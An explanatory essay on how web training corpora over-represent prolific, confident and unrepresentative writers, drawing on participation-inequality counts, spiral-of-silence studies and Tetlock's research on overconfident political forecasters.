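# How web-scale training text over-represents confident, performative and unrepresentative voices

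## What a web corpus samples, and why it matters for wisdom

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It picks up most of what it learns about language and the world during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. In this stage, it processes an enormous body of existing text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which developers then turn into the kind of assistant the public talks to through post-training (demonstrations, ratings, rewards).

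The text used to train a model is called a corpus, and for most models a large part of it comes from the web. The corpus holds so much of what people have written that it includes a lot of good sense, which is a serious reason to hope that a model will learn good sense from it with little extra effort. But the corpus is a sample, and nobody selected it for good sense.

### How people and programs make a corpus

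A web corpus begins with what people write in public, such as news stories, product reviews, encyclopaedia articles, forum replies and recipes. A page can be included only if somebody keeps it online and a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, finds it and saves a copy. Most developers rely at least partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University, describes the archive as monthly snapshots, each a partial copy of the sites that a crawler can reach from a starting list of addresses. That list goes back to a crowdsourcing effort in 2008. The archive leaves out pages behind a password and pages that no link leads to.

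After the crawl, developers extract the text by removing menus, adverts and code. They also remove duplicates. The survey reports that in several popular corpora, over half of the documents have at least one copy. Developers use rules or classifiers to filter out pages that look like spam, abuse or poor writing, and many mix in books, academic papers and program code. The model learns to predict the resulting text. The order of the steps and the size of the result vary between developers. Ziems and colleagues give 300 billion tokens for the Pile, 1 trillion for RedPajama and 7 trillion for Nemotron-CC, three well-known open collections.

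The people who wrote the pages in a web corpus were not writing for a model. Most do not know that their writing is in the corpus, and never agreed to its inclusion. A man who posts a furious review of a dishwasher to get his money back is not trying to give a balanced account of dishwashers, but the crawler saves his page anyway.

According to the survey, Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet. Large crawls favour wikis, news sites, blogs and other platforms where users supply the content, and they lean heavily toward English. An active minority of users produces most of what is on the web, and that minority includes disproportionately many people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. These claims come from a 2024 analysis of Common Crawl by Baack and a 2018 paper by Baeza-Yates on the biases of the web. The survey adds no measurements of its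 own, so the claims are only as reliable as those two works.

### The arithmetic of selection

Call any group of writers, or any manner of writing that one wants to keep track of, a voice. A voice's share of the corpus is proportional to a product of four terms:

number of people × public text per person × chance that a page stays online and a crawler saves it × chance that the page passes the filter

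With *n*, *t*, *k* and *f* for the four terms, the share of voice *i* is

*n*ᵢ*t*ᵢ*k*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*t*ⱼ*k*ⱼ*f*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the voices. This is bookkeeping and carries no empirical claim. It is useful because it shows where a skew can enter, and how large a correction would have to be.

In a hypothetical example, ninety careful people write one page each on a subject, and ten very confident people write forty pages each. The ten supply 400 of the 490 pages, or 82%. If a filter then keeps 30% of the careful pages but only 15% of the confident ones, 27 careful pages and 60 confident ones remain. The ten confident people still account for 69% of the text, even though the filter kept their pages at half the rate of everyone else's.

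The filter did so little because it only halved the ratio of confident to careful pages, which the difference in output had multiplied by forty. There is one confident writer for every nine careful ones, but each confident writer produces forty times as much, so the ratio of pages is 40 to 9 before filtering and 20 to 9 after. To restore a ratio of 1 to 9, the filter would have to pass only 0.75% of confident pages while still passing 30% of careful ones. If the crawler is also twice as likely to save a confident page, for example because more sites link to it, that cancels the filter's effect and returns the ratio to 40 to 9, with confident pages making up 82% of the total.

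The example is simplified. Confidence is a trait of pages more than of people. The same doctor may hedge in a journal and sound certain on a forum, and should then count under both voices. A voice's share of the corpus is also different from its influence on a model, which may learn a rare voice perfectly well. How a model absorbs a mixture of voices is a separate problem.

Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. Someone who knows a great deal but publishes none of it contributes nothing to the corpus, however lenient the filter. Upweighting, which means showing a model some sources more often than their share of the text, cannot help either, because there is no text to show.

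### Speech that leaves no text

Conversation is the largest omission from a web corpus. In *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay for The Guardian, Schneier and Palmer (2026) point out that training on written text leaves out most of what people say to one another. Models do get some speech from films and television, but it is scripted and comes from an odd selection of scenes. Police dramas, according to the essay, fill a quarter of prime-time programming. Schneier and Palmer mention one startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but they expect any large-scale effort to run into massive privacy problems.

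Two of the essay's observations matter more for wisdom than the loss of tone does. The first is that people are more vicious online than face to face, which psychologists call the online disinhibition effect. A flame war stays on the page permanently, while the phone call a week later in which the two people reconcile leaves no trace. A reader of the record would therefore learn much more about how people fall out than about how they get over it. The second observation comes from the classroom, where Schneier and Palmer find that people often discover what they think by trying to say it, and that unsure first attempts are the healthy human norm. Much of this happens aloud or in drafts, and writers usually clean up a text before publishing it, so even a careful author can look more certain on the page than she was while writing.

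The essay argues from examples without counting anything, and some of the examples prove less than they seem to. When somebody types "I hate Beth!", ChatGPT replies with a validation, an offer to listen and a question, at a length no friend would use in a live exchange. This may be because the training data lacks recorded talk, or because raters in post-training reward certain kinds of reply, and the essay offers no evidence to separate the two explanations. A more basic problem is that even if unrecorded speech differs from public writing, which is hard to dispute, it isn't necessarily wiser. People also gossip, bully and talk nonsense in private. The essay does establish that anyone who infers human judgment from what was written down is relying on a partial record, like a historian who studies Rome through its surviving Latin.

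### Unrepresentative of whom?

A corpus is unrepresentative only relative to what it ought to represent. In the invented example, the ten confident writers are 10% of the people but have 82% of the pages, so they are heavily over-represented relative to the whole group. But suppose the subject is repairing steam boilers, and the ten write so much because they are the only ones who have ever repaired one. Relative to people who know about boilers, the corpus over-represents the other ninety, who still have 18% of the pages.

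A skew is a difference between a voice's share of the corpus and its share of some stated population. At least three populations are worth distinguishing.

One population to compare a corpus against is everyone alive, or every adult in a country. This comparison is natural for questions of value, taste and politics, where a view counts because somebody holds it. It is also the easiest to check, because researchers can compare a model's answers with survey estimates of what a population thinks.

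A corpus can also be compared with the people who know the subject. This is normally the right comparison for questions of fact, because a corpus that mirrored the general public's beliefs about antibiotics or tides would misinform its readers. But deciding who knows the subject is difficult, and credentials help less with a topic like raising teenagers than they do in medicine.

Wise judges are people who reason well about questions the facts do not settle, such as whether a woman with two small children should take a better job abroad, or how a town should weigh flood defences against new housing. Knowing the subject is part of judging such questions well, but experts can be more confident than their evidence justifies, or overlook what lies outside their field. Nobody keeps a register of wise judges, so no survey can sample them.

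A corpus can misrepresent one of these populations and represent another well. We can learn a good deal from an archive of physics papers about what physicists think, but next to nothing about what most people think. The archive may not help us judge whether physicists are wise about the uses of physics. A corpus built to match an opinion poll exactly would represent the public perfectly and reproduce every popular mistake. When researchers find that web writers are richer or more Western than humanity at large, they have shown a skew relative to all people, but not yet that web writers know less or judge worse than others.

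### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Any claim about wise judges needs an account of what they do. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) combines several older theories into such an account. Psychologists and computer scientists wrote the paper together. One of them, Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo, had earlier led an attempt to find common ground among wisdom researchers.

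On their account, wisdom is for intractable problems, which calculation cannot settle. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake cannot be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them, or because the situation is changing while one decides. People meet such problems with two layers of strategy. The lower layer works on the problem itself, with rules of thumb, stories about what causes what, and formal tools such as risk scores. The upper layer is metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking, which manages the lower layer. Proverbs show why people need the upper layer. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but someone who has memorised both still has to work out which one to follow.

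Johnson and colleagues name six skills in the upper layer. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one knows and does not know, and epistemic deference is willingness to yield to somebody who knows better. Perspective-seeking means drawing on other people's points of view, and viewpoint balancing means giving their conflicting interests due weight. Scenario flexibility is the habit of considering different ways things could unfold. Context adaptability is noticing how a situation is like or unlike the previous one. In their example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history than she does, asks him, and eventually adopts his view. Most theories of wisdom add concern for other people and the common good.

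To trace how a corpus is skewed, the six can be reduced without much loss to three components: humility about one's own knowledge, attention to other perspectives, and recognition of uncertainty and change. Selection affects each at a different point. Humility becomes rarer if people who doubt themselves publish less than people who don't. Other perspectives become rarer if the writers come from few places and few walks of life. It is harder to see that things could have gone differently when the record keeps outcomes but loses the alternatives people had at the time.

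The paper also rejects the idea that wisdom belongs to a rare elite. Most people show these skills to some degree and have moments of both wisdom and folly. So in the comparison with wise judges, it is better to think of a population of wise *judgments*, to which nearly everyone has contributed a few, than of a class of wise people whom the crawler missed. According to the paper, researchers commonly measure wise reasoning by giving people a social dilemma, asking them to reflect on what should happen next, and having raters score the reflections against fixed criteria. Wise reasoning therefore leaves marks in words that one can look for in a corpus, though people can also write "I may be wrong about this" without meaning it.

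### The argument for wisdom by default

No text seems to have become the standard statement of the argument that pretraining yields wisdom by default. People lean on it more often than they spell it out. Reconstructed in premises, it would go something like this:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of wise judgment, along with a great deal of foolishness.
2. A model cannot become very good at predicting that writing without learning the patterns of thought behind it, the wise ones included.
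3. Foolish writers go wrong in all sorts of directions while sensible writers roughly agree, so across an enormous corpus the mistakes tend to cancel out.
4. Therefore what the model produces ordinarily, with no special steering, will lean toward wise judgment.

The first two premises support only the claim that the model can produce wise text. The claim that it does so by default also requires the third premise. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the disagreement probably comes from confusing them.

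*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models. Anthropic hopes that Claude can be ethical without first defining words like "goodness" and "wisdom", by drawing "on the full richness and subtlety of human practice". This presupposes that the model already has a good grasp of human practice, but the document does not claim that good judgment follows from that grasp. It sets out norms for the model to meet, and it warns that imperfect training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model knowing. This suggests that Anthropic does not expect wisdom by default.

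The objection from skew challenges the third premise. Mistakes cancel only if they are independent of one another, and selection makes them dependent. If confident people write more, confident mistakes all shift the average in the same direction. The expected squared error of an average of *n* independent observations is *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is the bias of the sampling procedure and σ² is the variance of single observations. A bigger corpus shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. A radio station that polls its own callers will not learn what the country thinks by taking ten times as many calls. In the invented case, the ten confident writers write 82% of the text whether the corpus has 490 pages or 490 billion.

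Schneier and Palmer come close to this objection when they warn against drawing conclusions about people from a selective slice of what people say. But they worry mostly about how models will change human speech and thought, and they do not present this concern as a reply to any argument about wisdom.

Web text seldom labels wise advice as wise. On a forum, a good reply can appear next to an equally fluent one that would ruin the person who followed it. This weakens a reasonable argument, based on chess, that models can learn wise judgment by default. A model can continue a grandmaster's game well even though most recorded games are by weaker players, because the strong play is in the data and the right opening moves elicit it. But chess games are recorded with results and often with the players' ratings, which the model can use to predict the kind of play that follows. Developers can supply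 the missing signal for advice in post-training by rewarding the better reply. This may work well, but the model's wisdom then depends heavily on whoever chose the rewards, so it no longer comes by default.

Johnson and colleagues expect a wise AI to notice what its training data lack, work out how the gap arose, and correct for it. Using this to rescue the default argument is close to circular, because the model would already need wisdom to learn wisdom from a skewed sample. It may not be wholly circular, since the model also learns from the web's textbooks on survey method and its many complaints about loud people online. Whether it applies this material to its own sources has to be tested, because reasoning alone will not tell us much more.

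The same paper raises a separate doubt that would apply even to a perfectly representative corpus. Training usually scores a model's outputs and ignores the reasoning behind them. Johnson and colleagues think a model trained this way could often copy a wise person's decisions without having the skills that produced them. They suspect that people learn their rules of thumb largely from experience and from one another, while the capacity to manage those rules is mainly a product of evolution. If the analogy holds, a model might learn every proverb ever written down without learning when each applies. They offer this as a starting point for thought and report no experiment that tests it. The argument also looks weaker where people write out their deliberation in full, as judges sometimes do, and some diarists, because the model then has to predict the reasoning too. Daphne the cardiologist probably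 does not write hers out. The patient's file will record the diagnosis but not the talk with the junior colleague in a corridor.

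## How a small share of people write most of the text

A voice's share of a corpus depends partly on how much public text each person writes, which varies enormously. On most platforms where researchers have counted, a small group writes most of the content and the majority only read. Researchers call this pattern participation inequality and the silent readers lurkers. Under a popular rule of thumb, the 90-9-1 rule, 90% of users only read, 9% comment on or edit what others have made, and 1% create. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Facebook users respond to false news, cites the rule as a common description of forums, blogs and social networks. The round numbers are meant to be easy to remember, and actual counts vary with the platform and with what researchers treat as a contribution.

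### What the counts show

The best-known count comes from *Contending with the 80/20 rule when studying online behavior*, an undated Pew Research Center article whose latest figures are from September 2020. It reports that the most active 10% of US adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults. Pew, an American polling organisation, uses a representative panel of users who let it match their survey answers to their accounts, so it can count people who hardly ever post, whom a researcher collecting tweets would miss.

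If 100 users write 100 tweets in total, the ten most active write 80, an average of eight each. The other ninety write the remaining 20, an average of about 0.22 each. The average heavy poster therefore writes as much as about 36 of the other users. This is close to the ratio in the previous section's invented example, where confident writers produced forty pages to everyone else's one. The median American on Twitter posted once a month.

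The most often repeated figure for Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, is that 3% of accounts produce a third of the content. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) takes it from an earlier study that followed active accounts for 18 months. That study scored comments with Google's Perspective API, a program that estimates what share of readers would find a comment toxic, meaning hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. About 3.1% of accounts had posted at least one comment that, by this estimate, nine in ten readers would find toxic. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the platform, over 559 million comments.

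The third includes every harmless comment those accounts made, so it doesn't mean that a third of Reddit is toxic. The way the researchers defined the group also guarantees some of the concentration, because a single comment over the threshold puts an account in it. Suppose every comment on Reddit has a one in ten thousand chance of crossing the threshold. Someone who writes ten comments then has a 0.1% chance of landing in the toxic group, and someone who writes five thousand has a chance of about 39%. Heavy commenters would be over-represented in the group even if they were no nastier than anyone else. The 3% figure also depends on the threshold, and it rose to 33.1% when Lee and colleagues counted comments that only half of readers would find toxic.

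Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports an even more lopsided split on TikTok, where the most active quarter of users made 98% of public videos. This figure is second-hand and deserves less trust than the others. Pew also counted videos on YouTube, among channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. The last column of the table applies the same division as above to each case.

| Population | Group | Share of members | Share of output | Output of one member relative to one outsider |
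|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults on Twitter (Pew Research Center) | Most active | 10% | 80% | 36 |
| Active Reddit accounts (Lee and colleagues) | At least one severely toxic comment | 3.1% | 33.3% | 16 |
| Popular YouTube channels (Pew Research Center) | Most productive | 10% | 70% | 21 |
| TikTok users (Silicon Canals) | Most active | 25% | 98% | 147 |

Particular kinds of speech can be even scarcer. In the French study, only 7.1% of 294,988 people who had commented on Facebook posts had ever challenged a claim, and 83.7% of those did so only once. The count excludes people who read without commenting. Many of the other 92.9% may have had doubts they didn't post, which a crawler can't collect.

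Misleading posts also come from a minority of users. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) uses Twitter data starting in March 2020 and counts users as creators of misleading content if at least a fifth of their tweets are misleading. By that test, 8% of users were creators, or 13% in a filtered version of the same network. These percentages can't go into the table because the test is based on the share of a user's tweets that are misleading, regardless of how many they post.

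### Counting posts and counting people

Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 American adults in three studies between June 2023 and April 2024 to find out whether the public understands this concentration. On average, participants guessed that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted something severely toxic, while the measured share was 3.1%. The guess was too high even under the loosest threshold for toxicity. The 185 people in the second study sorted sample comments much as the program had, yet all but eight still overestimated the number of such accounts, so confusion about the word "toxic" doesn't explain the error.

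Participants in the first study also estimated that those accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content. This was close to the true figure of a third, even though they were far off about how many such people there were. Participants in the third study felt better and thought less badly of the nation's morals after the researchers told them the real numbers, but they became no less cynical and no more trusting in general.

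Pew illustrates the same mistake with an invented sample of 1,000 Twitter accounts, in which 999 people tweet once each and one person tweets 1,000 times about the Philadelphia Eagles football team. Half of the tweets are about the Eagles, but only 0.1% of the people have mentioned them. For this reason, Pew usually reports shares of people rather than tweets. The hashtag #BlackLivesMatter appeared nearly 50 million times across Twitter in two weeks of 2020, yet Pew estimates that only 3% of US adults on the platform used it between November 2019 and September 2020.

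Pretraining treats each post as a separate example, regardless of who wrote it. If one fan writes a thousand tweets and 999 other people write one each, the fan supplies just over half of the tweets the model trains on. Removing duplicates reduces this imbalance only if the fan repeats himself word for word.

### Few authors, or different authors

The evidence so far shows volume skew, which means that a few people write most of the text. It doesn't yet show that the corpus misrepresents what people think. That depends on opinion skew, which means that the people who write hold different views from those who don't. If the heavy writers were a random sample of the population, there would be a lot of volume skew but no opinion skew.

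The relation between them is exact. Let person *i* write *w*ᵢ words and hold a view *x*ᵢ, scored for instance from 0 (firmly against a new airport) to 10 (firmly for it). Then

average view per word − average view per person = ρ × (σ_w / *w̄*) × σ_x

Here ρ is the correlation between how much people write and what they think, σ_w / *w̄* is the standard deviation of writing volume divided by its mean, and σ_x is the standard deviation of views. The difference is zero when ρ is zero, however few people do the writing, and otherwise grows in proportion to σ_w / *w̄*. In Pew's figures, the top tenth of users write four fifths of the tweets. If everyone in the top tenth wrote the same amount, and so did everyone in the rest, σ_w / *w̄* would be about 2.3. The real value must be higher because people within each group differ too. Even at 2.3, a correlation of only 0.1 would shift the average view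 by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

This difference is the bias *b* in the earlier formula for the error of an average, and a bigger corpus does not shrink it. Uneven volume does less harm when prolific writers hold the same opinions as everyone else. It still reduces the number of independent voices, which statisticians estimate as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². By that formula, 1,000 Twitter users with Pew's distribution are equivalent to at most 155 equally active ones, and Pew's 1,000 accounts with the Eagles fan included are equivalent to about four. The loss hardly matters on a subject with millions of authors, but on one with thirty, such as the repair of an unusual boiler, a single enthusiast may write most of the text a model is trained on.

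### Whether heavy writers think differently

There is good reason to think that people who post often about American politics differ from those who don't. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites a Pew poll taken just before the 2020 election in which 70% of US social media users said they rarely or never posted about political and social issues. Only 9% said they posted often, and they tended to be either very Democratic or very Republican. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a review of research from psychology and political science, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue more generally that the norms people meet on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline. They say this leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the rest of the group believes.

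Researchers who study public opinion through posts can make the same misjudgment. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Lisa Oswald, William Small Schulz and three colleagues, warns that both citizens and scholars see only the small visible part of public opinion. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports that Oswald and colleagues suggest showing users how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. Crawled pages seldom include even that much information about their silent readers.

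Barath (2023), in *Study cautions that opinions drawn from social media are skewed*, reports work by the computer scientist Neeti Pokhriyal that distinguishes selection bias, which concerns who joins a platform, from participation bias, which concerns who posts after joining. Selection bias can skew a platform's text before anyone posts, and participation bias could still skew it even if the members matched the country's population perfectly.

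*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) compared the political leanings of content shared on Reddit's r/politics, a very large forum for US political news, with those of its active members. It found that 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. The paper classified content by the leanings of the news outlets that members linked to, which are a rough guide to what the person posting the link believes.

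Zhao and colleagues tested one explanation, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence". The theory holds that people who think they hold a minority view keep quiet for fear of disapproval, which makes the view look rarer than it is and leads still more people to keep quiet. Existing posts can't be used to test this because they don't include the opinions people held back. Instead, the researchers had a language model propose contentious topics for each of twelve political forums, had members confirm that the topics were acceptable there, and then surveyed members on whether they would post their views. They received 439 responses. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority.

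A reluctance of that size is enough to produce the gap on r/politics. If the 58.6% who are liberal post freely and the other 41.4% post half as often, liberals write 58.6 / (58.6 + 20.7), or about 74%, of the posts. The close match with the measured 74.4% is partly luck, because the two measurements come from different exercises and not everyone in the 41.4% disagrees with the liberals or feels outnumbered.

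The spiral of silence favours whichever side is dominant in a given forum, which need not be the extreme one. Zhao and colleagues note that the distortion can arise in liberal, conservative and mixed spaces. Some of the distortions from left and right might therefore cancel out in a corpus drawn from many forums. People who are outnumbered in every forum would still be missing, and so might moderates who feel outnumbered everywhere.

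Surveys of willingness are limited because people may not do what they say. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, observed what people did. They recruited 520 Reddit users in the United States, assigned them at random to six private forums, and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in June and July 2024. Because the forums were new, the researchers could see who became a lurker and who became a heavy writer, and they had survey answers from both groups. 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and the most active person wrote 114.

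The analysis separated whether people wrote anything from how much the writers wrote. People who found the discussion toxic, polarised or ignorant were more likely to write nothing, but those who did write wrote more than other writers. Writers who felt further from the group's opinion also wrote more, which looks like the reverse of the spiral of silence.

The two studies can both be right, since Zhao and colleagues asked whether people speak up at all and this result concerns how much they say once they do. Most people who feel outnumbered would drop out, and the few who remain would argue at length. Oswald and colleagues cite earlier evidence that strong opponents speak up more readily than moderate ones. If that holds beyond politics, minority views do enter the written record, but it is mainly their most stubborn defenders who write them down.

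Other results from the experiment suggest that heavy writers are not always very different from other people. The opinions of active and silent participants changed in much the same way over the four weeks. The comments were mild, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so participation can be very unequal without the discussion being hostile. However, the participants knew that researchers were watching, and most were liberals talking to other liberals, so the experiment could not show much about how extremists behave.

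In two of the forums, Oswald and colleagues paid participants $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment. Participation became somewhat more equal, but much of the gap remained, which shows how hard it is to change the roles of commenter and lurker. Reminders to be civil had no detectable effect. Several participants explained that they "could not add anything", and some felt "intimidated by the sophistication" of the others. These few remarks weakly suggest that some silence comes from the humility that psychologists count as part of wisdom, and some from shyness. Nobody has shown that lurkers as a group have better judgment than the people whose comments they read.

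### Who the heavy writers are

Sex is the trait with the most evidence. *Who Authors the Internet?* (Kuntz and Silva, 2023) cites earlier surveys in which women made up 31% of Reddit users and 9% of Wikipedia editors. Both figures are old, and the Wikipedia one dates from about 2010. The Reddit experiment had about as many women as men, and no demographic trait significantly predicted who stayed silent, but among those who commented, men wrote more. Men may therefore be over-represented both because they outnumber women on a platform and because they write more when they comment.

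Men and women also tend to write about different subjects. Kuntz and Silva cite a 2006 study of blogs in which men of all ages wrote more about politics, technology and money, and women wrote more about their personal lives. If women write too little of a corpus, it would then also contain too little about personal life. Few kinds of writing come closer to practical wisdom than accounts of how people got through a divorce or looked after a dying parent, and a corpus of patents and political argument will not have enough of them.

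There is little evidence on age and education. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) state in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that Common Crawl text comes disproportionately from younger men, citing Kuntz and Silva as one of two sources. But Kuntz and Silva estimated only sex, so any support for "younger" must come from the other source. In the Reddit experiment, education did not distinguish lurkers from people who posted, but most of the sample had degrees, which makes a difference hard to detect.

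Political interest is a better predictor of how much people write, at least about politics. In the experiment, the heavier commenters were more interested in politics and had described themselves beforehand as people who often comment online. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier research that links speaking up to certain personality traits and to certainty in one's opinion. The link with certainty can make web text overconfident before style or editing has any effect, because doubt can keep people from posting at all. Oswald and colleagues add that heavy writers may be people who aren't put off by hostility, a trait with no obvious connection to good judgment.

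### From platforms to a web corpus

All these studies describe platforms rather than web crawls, and no census of Common Crawl's authors exists. Stoltz and colleagues point out that much of social media is missing from Common Crawl because it requires a login. The crawl's most frequent domains in December 2025 included two blog hosts, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's website and Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopaedias. Many pages on such sites have no single author whose opinions could be surveyed. In the AboutMe collection of websites that have an "about" page, three quarters of the sites belong to organisations, and the individuals behind the rest work most often in the arts and media. The Pew ratio of 36 to 1 may therefore be too high or too low for crawled text.

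*Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews behavioural research and finds that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who look for it. But a crawler that reaches a page will save it however few people have read it, so text that the public mostly avoids can still end up in a corpus.

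Kuntz and Silva came closest to a census when they estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They multiplied each source's share of the training mix by a guess at the proportion of women among its authors, then added the results. Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, and they put women's share there at 19%. A collection of pages linked from Reddit made up 22%, with women at 31%. Books made up 16%, with women at 50%, and Wikipedia 3%, with women at 9%.

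Kuntz and Silva stress that their estimate requires many assumptions, and they present it partly as a complaint about developers who do not disclose their data. The weakest assumption concerns Common Crawl, where the 19% is an equally weighted average of figures for patents, Wikipedia and journalism, as if those three represented the whole archive. The total would rise to about 37% if all of Common Crawl resembled journalism, for which they use 37%, and fall to about 20% if it all resembled Wikipedia. Women are a minority of the authors in either case, provided the other guesses are sound. At least one is doubtful, because the 31% is the share of women among Reddit's users, who linked to the pages but mostly did not write them.

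## Opinion writing and overconfident claims

How confident a corpus's authors sound depends partly on what they are writing, and can't be inferred from their sex and politics. Someone writing a boiler manual has to get it right, because readers will soon find out if it's wrong. A columnist who predicts the fall of a government has to hold readers' attention for one morning, and hardly anyone will check two years later whether the government fell.

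If columns like that make up much of a corpus, a model trained on it may learn to sound more certain than the writers' knowledge justified. This would require commentators to sound surer than they should, and the corpus to contain a lot of commentary. There is good evidence that experts are overconfident when they forecast politics, and rough evidence on how much opinion a corpus contains. It is harder to establish whether web text as a whole is overconfident, and one count of certain and uncertain phrases partly suggests that it isn't.

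### Why commentary rewards certainty

Most readers can't check a commentator's reasoning about oil prices, so they judge by signs that are easier to notice, such as how confident he sounds. Psychologists call taking confidence for competence the confidence heuristic. It is often sensible, as long as bluffers get caught. A plumber who immediately says which valve has failed usually knows more than one who hesitates, and if he is bluffing, the customer will soon find out and call someone else next time.

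In *The problem with punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that experts who claim too much seldom face consequences for being wrong, because no society has a widely trusted way of tracking their accuracy. Even viewers who value accuracy can't easily tell that they are giving it up when they change channels. He offers a thought experiment in which a media executive needs a bigger audience and can choose between two experts. One weighs the arguments and concludes that things will probably stay as they are, while the other grips viewers with talk of radical Islamists seizing power and oil prices soaring. Tetlock expects the executive to book the second. The example is hypothetical, but the incentive it describes seems plausible.

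Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give two examples in their Cato Unbound essay *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). Every December, *The Economist* publishes an issue of forecasts, which people read eagerly and then forget. The issue for 2011 missed the uprisings in the Middle East, the Japanese earthquake and the killing of Osama bin Laden. Even people who pay for forecasts may not care whether they are right. During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them for planning.

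The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply summarised in the same issue of Cato Unbound, suggests that people make many predictions to show which side they are on or to signal authority, and that neither purpose depends on the prediction coming true. Weather forecasters, by contrast, make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock rank them, along with bridge players, among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied.

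A political column from 2011, like most advice on the web, usually includes no record of whether it turned out to be right. The corpus may also contain later reports of what happened, so a model could in principle compare the two. But the training objective doesn't require that comparison, and the confident column remains an example of how people write about politics.

### Tetlock's forecasting study

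The best-known evidence on commentators' accuracy is in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which examines what good judgment about the future is and why experts so often lack it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They took part anonymously. The project ran for about twenty years, long enough to see how most of the forecasts turned out.

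In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

Sources differ on the number of predictions. Gardner and Tetlock give about 28,000, *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) about 29,000, and the Journal of Accountancy 82,361. The largest figure probably counts each of the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

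The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

A standard way of scoring forecasts shows how much this costs. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. If somebody says *p* about events that happen with frequency *q*, the average score is

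(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and lower is better. The *q*(1 − *q*) part reflects how unpredictable the events are, and (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for poor calibration. An expert who says 90% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.04 + 0.21, or 0.25. Anyone who answers 50% to every question also scores 0.25. By this measure, the expert's overconfidence has cancelled out everything he knew.

Long-range forecasts were much less accurate. In ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005, the optimists whom Tetlock calls boomsters gave a probability of 65% to happy outcomes that came about 15% of the time. Doomsters gave 70% to bleak outcomes that came about 12% of the time, and several countries they expected to break up, including Canada, were still intact when Tetlock wrote. With these averages, the formula gives boomsters a score of 0.38 and doomsters 0.44, both worse than the score for assigning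 every outcome a 50% probability.

The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock took the names of the two styles from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain many things with one big idea, while foxes draw on many sources and accept complications. As a group, the hedgehogs did clearly worse than chance. The foxes beat chance and sometimes beat the rule that predicts more of the same, though not by much.

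Hedgehogs were also much more likely than foxes to call something "certain" or "impossible", and more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes often said "maybe" and filled their explanations with "but" and "although". Researchers can count words like these in a corpus, so the study is relevant to training text as well as to political science.

### Prominence and accuracy

The media seem to prefer hedgehogs. Tetlock says that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits on Google. According to a passage from Tetlock's book that Stafforini reproduces in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (*r* = 0.37) and less in the limelight (*r* = 0.28).

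The correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and lower prominence is modest. If both traits are normally distributed and we split the experts in half on each, about 59% of the more balanced half would also be in the less prominent half, compared with 50% by chance. Many balanced thinkers would still be prominent, and many less balanced ones would be obscure.

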